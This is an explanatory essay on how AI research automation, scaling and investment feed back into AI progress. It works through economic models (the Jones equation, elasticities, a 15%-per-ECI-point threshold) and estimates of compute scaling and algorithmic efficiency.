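# How scaling, automated research and deployment feed back into AI progress

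## The cycle and the terms needed to describe it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use AI models to help develop the next ones. They also sell access to their models, and the revenue, along with money from investors who expect further sales, pays for more chips and data. Progress in AI therefore feeds back into itself through both research and funding. Economics and measurement matter as much as computer science in determining how strong that feedback is and whether it could drive progress without growing help from outside.

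A turn of the cycle starts with a developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that has specialised chips and a set of methods: a design for the neural network (its architecture), a procedure for training it on data, and code that makes the procedure run fast. The developer runs these methods on the chips for weeks or months to produce a model. Its researchers then use the model to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, suggest which experiments to run. Methods that improve on the old ones are used to build the next model. Meanwhile, customers pay to use the current model and investors add money because they expect more customers, which gives the developer a larger budget for the next one. Use of the model can also produce data on what people wanted and where the model failed.

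Much of this work now goes through agent systems, which consist of one or more AI models that use tools over many steps, often with many copies working in parallel. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this change happened inside the company. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 agents began editing whole files, and they now also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Developers can put a better model into their existing agent systems, so those systems also improve with each turn of the cycle.

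*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the cycle in a research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and defines it as one in which each round's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. The cycle does not require a program that rewrites itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the cycle at the same level and includes the delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results. Staff have to test a new model and learn to use it, and its successor still needs a training run, so two cycles of equal strength can run at very different speeds.

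### Compute, algorithms and capability

Compute, the field's word for computation as a resource, has three uses. *Training compute* creates a model. *Inference compute* runs a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research. *Experimental compute* is used for trial runs that test ideas and do not produce a released model. These uses compete for chips, and the trial runs are large. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), in which nine economists model the cycle, includes this estimate in its evidence.

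*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*, so doubling both quadruples it. This treats a better algorithm as interchangeable with more compute, which is only right if the algorithm helps small and large training runs equally.

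Capability has no natural unit, and researchers mostly use two measures. One is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, and the model may need far less. Anthropic puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.6, two years later, at 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. At the 50% success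 rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, so it is not yet reliable enough to do them unsupervised.

### The research loop and the economic loop

In the *research loop*, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. In the *economic loop*, more capable models bring in more revenue or investment, which buys more compute and data for the next models. The economic loop can run through one firm's budget or through a whole economy, where growth in GDP funds the chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is self-evidently already at work within single firms, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

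Economists describe each link in such a loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. An elasticity of 0.5 between research staff and discoveries means that 10% more staff produce roughly 5% more discoveries. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or team. An engineer who gets twice as much done with an agent has an uplift of two. The company's research need not double in pace, because its inputs may be *complements*, which are of little use without each other, so the scarcer one limits output. For example, ten times as many ideas for training methods achieve little without chips to test them on.

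The two loops also require different skills from a model. Research depends on skill at improving algorithms, while revenue depends on skill at whatever customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. They allow that narrow capabilities may improve faster, since a computer can often check automatically whether code runs faster but can much less easily check whether a business plan is good. In that case, the research loop could speed up while the effect on the economy stayed modest. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Easily checked tasks include a good deal of mathematics and software that people pay for, and narrow progress may spill over into broad capabilities.

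### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI is improving AI could mean any of four things. Cunningham and colleagues name and define each one. Their definitions are paraphrased here, each with the question it leaves open.

| Their term | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | The outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow | Whether the effect is large or trivial |
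| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies do replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is sufficient to keep accelerating progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour | How long the acceleration lasts |
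| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Which real limit stops it first |

Feedback alone is a weak claim. Machine tools make machine tools, and most technologies arguably contribute something to their own development.

Automating research does not by itself determine whether AI progress speeds up. Suppose AI did all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If each improvement made the next one harder to find, and gains in capability did not make up for the added difficulty, progress would slow down. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would keep speeding up even if human labour did not grow, so a company could have it while people still chose the research questions. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the combined elasticities around the loops are high enough.

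Automation also comes in degrees. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions since 1965, quotes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra. "Adequacy" is reached when AIs can just barely keep a sector producing without any humans, though a laboratory at this stage could still have good reason to keep its researchers. "Parity" is reached when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity.

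Growth that accelerates without limit may or may not reach infinity at a fixed date, as two simple equations show. Let y stand for capability and dy/dt for the speed at which it improves. If dy/dt = y² and y starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t). Capability doubles after half a unit of time, reaches ten times its starting value after nine tenths, and becomes infinite at t = 1. If instead dy/dt = y ln y, starting from any value above 1, the growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose work is also in Cunningham's collection, call the finite case a Type I growth explosion and the infinite case Type II. No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that reaches infinity at a fixed date must be missing some limit, perhaps energy or chips, that takes effect before then.

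### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

This cycle is usually called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but people use the term for different claims. A note for METR sorts recent uses by how much they require. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback from models to model improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In the Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark use it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In his newsletter, which Cunningham also quotes, Clark applies the term both to that "maximalist" version and to a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

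Whether RSI has begun depends on how it is defined. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI claimed to see "early signs" of it in current systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Yet in a paper from the policy institute RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. These statements don't conflict, because they describe different stages, and a headline that RSI has or has not arrived is of little use unless readers know which stage it refers to.

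Recursive self-improvement can also be defined by whether a system gets better at improving itself, rather than by the share of work that AI does. The forum LessWrong, in its entry *recursive self improvement*, defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. Under this definition, a system that tunes a program a thousand times does not qualify if it is no better at tuning at the end. Wen (2026) takes a similar view in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature. Wen finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that the studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

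The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) also needs defining. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI, from "hard RSI", in which an AI alters its own design and keeps its memories and goals. The cycle of chips, laboratories and customers requires only easy RSI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" is, but has a more substantial worry that progress in code, where a machine can verify the results, does not show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. This is a fair objection to inferring full autonomy from coding results, but not to the weaker claim that feedback exists.

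Cunningham and colleagues stopped using "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, questions that data could answer.

### From Good's argument to models of the whole cycle

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good assumes that automated design leads to runaway growth, but Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not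 follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input becomes a bottleneck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In a post of 1 December 2008, which a forum later summarised as *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process able to improve other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. He thought anything that looked like human-scale progress was extremely unlikely. In the comment thread *sustained strong recursion*, from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described recursion as a change from y = F(t), where capability follows a path over time, to dy/dt = F(y), where the present level of capability sets the speed of improvement. He stressed that this does not by itself bring acceleration, because the process stalls wherever F is flat or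 bounded. His example was the self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code for machines and can make its own code faster, but does not improve explosively. One objection raised in reply was that it remained an open question which AIs, if any, would add the extra power to the growth equation.

That question is central, and a positive answer rests on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", also in Cunningham's collection, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, a claim nobody can settle by argument alone.

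Since then, models have helped to build models for years, and capability has neither stalled nor exploded. This does not rule out "flatline or FOOM", because growing numbers of researchers and chips can sustain progress that would otherwise slow. Growth economists have found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. A smooth record of AI progress therefore does not show how strong the internal feedback is.

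Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this approach to AI in 2017 and derived conditions under which automation could produce accelerating or even explosive economic growth. In 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* combined the scaling of compute, the automation of work and the investment that funds them in one model. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as one of the early formal models of how fast AI might take off. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek generalised the approach to a network of research sectors, where an innovation in one sector can speed up work in the others and higher output funds more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

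## When feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Each improvement in AI methods makes the next one easier to find, because better models help with the search, but also harder, because researchers have used up another of the available ideas. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists had an equation for the second effect long before anyone applied it to AI, and it takes one more step to add the research loop.

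### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives growth in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort brings only 1.41 times the progress, and doubling the speed of progress takes four times the effort. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that copying a factory doubles the output of goods, but a research team that copies another finds the same algorithm again, and the second copy of the algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers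 help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × R^λ × A^(−β). With constant effort, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and it falls faster when β is larger. If β is 1 and efficiency takes one year to double, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

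Efficiency can keep growing at a steady percentage only if effort grows too. The ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, is this steady growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 10% a year, a return of 2 sustains efficiency growth of 20% a year, while a return of 0.5 sustains only 5%.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated this return in several fields in *Estimating Idea Production*. They fitted versions of the Jones equation to the data and compared the results with a common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort.

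| Field | Return from fitting the equation | Return from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | 3.54 | 4.17 |

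The shortcut gave a higher value than the fit in every field, and for Stockfish it was almost three times as high. Stockfish also has the best data of the software fields. The other four software estimates each rely on a single figure for long-run progress, so they are very uncertain. For reinforcement learning, for example, the 90% range runs from 0.46 to 3.67.

It is hard to show even that more research effort causes faster progress. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of records provided only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, in which case extra research would have made no difference. They could rule this out for Stockfish, but they warn that people may have put more effort into the program when it looked promising.

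### Adding the research loop

In the Jones equation, research effort is an outside input. Once AI does research, better methods also increase the effort that goes into finding more of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the simplest case, in which AI does all the research. Research effort R then equals the amount of compute multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI researchers run on it. If compute is fixed, R^λ contributes a factor of A^λ, which combines with the existing A^(1−β) to give A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if this exponent is above 1, which means that λ is larger than β, or equivalently that the return to research is above 1. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with AI researchers becoming more numerous but no more intelligent.

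In today's laboratories, AI does only part of the research, and new methods help mainly by making models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule about elasticities that covers these cases.

Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up the discovery of new methods by 0.8%. The 1% rise in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%. Elasticities multiply along a loop because each link acts only on the change that the previous link passes to it. If one link has an elasticity of zero, the loop has no effect, however strong the other links are.

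Efficiency also affects discovery directly, through the exponent 1−β. If this exponent is 0.3, the same 1% rise speeds up discovery by 0.3% directly and by 0.4% through better models, for a total of 0.7%. The elasticities of the loops add up to a total elasticity, E, because their effects start from the same change and act on the same result. Acceleration is self-sustaining if E exceeds 1 while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant.

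A further loop can therefore push the total past 1 when the main loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues consider one candidate, research into running models with less compute, which lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. They think this loop is currently weak because agents given a larger budget soon stop finding improvements. The economic loops add their own terms, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these with the research loops in one general condition.

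### Slowing, steady and accelerating progress

If E stays constant, the speed of progress is proportional to A^E and the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. E was 0.7 in the example above. If the link from capability to discovery were 1.4 instead of 0.8, E would be 1, and if it were 2, E would be 1.3. The table shows each case, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

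| Total elasticity E | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

When E is 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in 30 years. When E is exactly 1, the pace is constant. Economists call this case a knife edge, because the slightest change in E makes progress either slow down or speed up. When E is 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit within about 5.3 years.

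No laboratory could follow the last of these curves for long, because the twentieth doubling would take about a week, less time than a single training run. Ord calls the time for one turn of the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if it stays fixed, capability remains finite on every date, however large each improvement is. Capability can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. An E above 1 is therefore good evidence that progress would speed up from its present level, but we can infer little from it about how far progress would go.

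Tadepalli uses the same test for acceleration at a given moment, but he reserves the term "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that continues in the long run. In his model, long-run acceleration requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less compute.

### The threshold of 15% per point

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers into one measure of research effort. They assume that all of these inputs face the same difficulty in finding new ideas, which allows them to use the record of human research to predict the results of AI research. The total elasticity is then

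E = (1 − β) + λ × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

E exceeds 1 when the last term is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition in the form that they use:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, using the shortcut of dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. For efficiency, they use a 2024 estimate that it triples every year. They assume that research effort triples too, since staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

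They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on a comparison of ECI scores with training compute across many models. Because a percentage of an index score has no clear meaning, they count each additional ECI point as the same proportional gain in capability. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, as the definition of effective compute implies.

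They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be for feedback to sustain itself. With a return of 1, the required response is 1 divided by 6.5, meaning each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

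The same threshold can be worked out from doublings of efficiency. With a return of 1, a laboratory needs twice the research effort to make each doubling as quickly as the last. A doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, so the feedback sustains itself only if those points double research effort, which takes an increase of 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic's own staff. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI raised engineers' productivity at all. A fourfold gain over the 16 points from that model to Claude Opus 4.8 works out to about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by slightly less than half, and the product of the three terms would be 0.56.

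On these figures, the research loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, so progress would slow if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

### Why a reported twelvefold uplift would not be enough

To meet the threshold over all 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold (e^(16/6.5)). This is higher than 1.15^16 because the 15% is a continuously compounded rate. Even if Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 12 instead of four, the condition might still not have been met.

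People's estimates of their own uplift are unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also unclear what the figure measures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, in which AI helps the company as much as if all its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour. The author would expect advanced AI much sooner if he believed this.

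A true 12-fold uplift on people's tasks would still not raise research effort 12-fold, because research also needs compute for experiments. The gap depends on how much of research effort comes from labour. Cunningham and colleagues argue that in a laboratory that spends its money well, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share applied to research as a whole and stayed fixed, a 12-fold gain in labour would raise research effort only 2.3-fold, or about 5% per ECI point. The reported fourfold gain would raise it by about 3% per ECI point.

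This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a better model can also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability separately from coding. A model decides which experiments to run on an AI research problem and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the rest. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each set the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half their compute. If this carried over to real laboratories, better models would act like extra experimental compute as well as extra labour. It may not carry over, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

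The 16-point gap is uncertain because it separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8 on the ECI, while the uplift staff reported was for Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scored four points more than Opus 4.8, the gap would be 20 points, the required rise in research effort would be about 22-fold, and the reported uplift would amount to only 7% per point. The uplift per point would instead be higher if uplift started below 1. One influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. If uplift started at 0.8, the later fourfold figure would represent a fivefold gain, or 10% per point.

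### How firm the threshold is

In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe their calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The threshold also depends on the return to research. The estimate that efficiency triples each year is for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the 3.5-fold estimate lowers the threshold to between 13% and 14% per ECI point. The tenfold estimate lowers it to about 7%, in which case the 9% inferred from the staff survey would be enough.

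That is not a strong reason to think that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The tenfold estimate dates from 2026, and research effort may also have grown much faster by then. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were also growing tenfold a year, the return would again be 1 and the threshold 15%. A reliable estimate requires measuring both growth rates over the same period, and laboratories do not publish the figures needed for this.

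Tadepalli estimates a closely related return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the loop to sustain itself, one ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 34% if the return to research were 0.45, but only 6% if it were 2.52. The 9% figure falls well inside this range, so even if the survey is right, it remains uncertain whether the loop is strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing term, without asking staff about their productivity. Older data on the trade-off between training compute and inference compute suggest that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The threshold of 15% can be reached only if that share exceeds about half at the upper figure, and even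 a share of 100% would fall just short at the lower one. No laboratory has published its share, and the trade-off data are out of date, but this method gives little support to the idea that the loop was already strong enough when human salaries and experiments took most of the money.

The ECI is an imperfect measure for this purpose too, because it does not separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. If the narrow ones improve faster, the score may understate how much a one-point gain is worth to a laboratory.

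### Why the elasticities may be rising, and what could lower them

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have contributed more than the earlier ones. Suppose the first eight points raised uplift from 1 to only 1.2, and the next eight raised it from 1.2 to 4. The average would still be 9%, but the rate over the last eight points would be 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticities are probably rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 could do much useful research.

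Another reason to expect a rise is that as laboratories spend more of their research budget on running AI models, an improvement in the models affects more of the total effort. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that this shift is happening, although the share could still be small.

The evidence from experiment design is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at matching a good human result, but their progress beyond it has not accelerated. Newer models may therefore save a laboratory a lot of compute on familiar kinds of problems without increasing the rate of discovery by as much.

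The elasticities could also fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until little room for improvement remains. For example, if the code that runs on a laboratory's chips already achieves 50% of the highest possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress then depends on the parts that AI has not been speeding up.

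Trammell raises a different problem, about λ. In the Jones equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion, which he considers implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. Past increases in research effort were slow enough for tools and organisation to keep up, but a laboratory with automated researchers could multiply their number very quickly.

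Better ways to coordinate agents would raise the limit on how many can work usefully at once. AI researchers have advantages over people in coordinating, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for acceleration still applies. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate but cannot keep it rising indefinitely, even when the return to research estimated from past data is above 1.

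## What more compute and better algorithms add to capability

The threshold of 15% per ECI point depends on how much capability a laboratory gains from extra training compute, and on the assumption that a better algorithm adds as much capability as the compute it saves would. Researchers have measured the effect of compute many times. The assumption about algorithms is less certain, and whether the research loop could keep running on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on it.

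### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from the resources that went into it. The usual measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

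loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, a developer could make both the model and the data about 3.2 times as large, and the loss would fall to 1.86. This small drop would remove about 30% of the error above the 1.69 floor. Another tenfold increase would remove about 30% of what was left, so steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying.

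*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which ten times the compute removed only about 19% of the reducible error. The exact percentage depends on the data and on how developers divide text into tokens.

### From effective compute to ECI points

A scaling law describes one set of training methods. It can be extended to better methods by assuming that capability depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T.

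The ECI rises almost linearly with the natural log of training compute, and the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use is the approximate slope of that line. Multiplying compute by some factor therefore adds about 6.5 × ln(factor) points. Ten times the compute adds 6.5 × 2.3, or about 15 points, which is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 6.5 points per e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in effective compute, fivefold growth adds about 10.5 points a year, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7.1. Together they would increase effective compute fifteenfold and add 17.6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen more slowly since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year, which corresponds to effective compute growing about nine- or tenfold a year.

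The difference of about three points could have several causes. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, and even less about the compute they use after pretraining, so the fivefold figure may be out of date. A November 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put compute spending growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is only a rough check, because each dollar buys more computation every year, but the money also pays for more than training runs.

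The slope may also be too steep. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison that doesn't separate the two counts some of the gain from algorithms as a gain from compute. Tadepalli cites a different breakdown, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI. It attributes 0.30 units of yearly growth on the paper's index to software and 0.27 to compute. The same split of 14.5 ECI points a year would give about 7.6 points to software and about 6.9 to compute.

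For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point must raise research effort by a minimum percentage, which is inversely proportional to the number of points algorithms add each year. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms add 7.1 points a year. If they add 7.6, the threshold falls only to 14%. But if compute added 10.5 of the observed 14 to 15 points, algorithms added only about four, and the threshold rises to about 27%.

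### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude, partly because they measure different things. The common figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted scaling laws to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR's time horizons. It divides the growth rate of the horizon by the horizon's response to compute to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracts the growth rate of training compute and attributes the remainder to algorithms. The tenfold figure, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also covers the whole training process.

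| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold, usually rounded to 3 (95% range 1.8 to 6.3) | Accuracy at predicting text, after pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (95% range 1.9 to 37) | Time horizon, after the whole training process |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6-fold, if compute grew fivefold | Score on an index of many benchmarks |
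| Epoch AI | 10-fold | Capability after the whole training process |

The pretraining figure should be the lowest, because it leaves out later stages such as training a model to reason. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with a slope of 6.5, because tenfold progress in algorithms would add 15 ECI points a year by itself, leaving no gain to attribute to compute. The estimate from time horizons is too wide to rule out much, and it relies on a response to compute that Whitfill and colleagues measured in only two families of open models.

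Other studies measure the cost of using a model. One, cited by Tadepalli, tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a 3.2-fold gain per year. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a similar price-based estimate alongside the pretraining figure and a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a smaller model that copies a larger one's answers can be much cheaper to run even if developers haven't improved how they train the largest models.

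A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. For each level of capability, the author measures how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it has fallen. This shows how quickly it gets easier to catch up with a level that other developers may already have reached, sometimes with the help of their models. It does not show how fast the leading developer improves its own methods. In a forum discussion of the paper, the author conceded that the data leave out closed models without good compute estimates, but expected this to make the result too low.

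Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined.

### Algorithms that need scale

A single yearly rate holds for all training runs only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does by rebuilding older models. They compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the leading type before transformers appeared in 2017.

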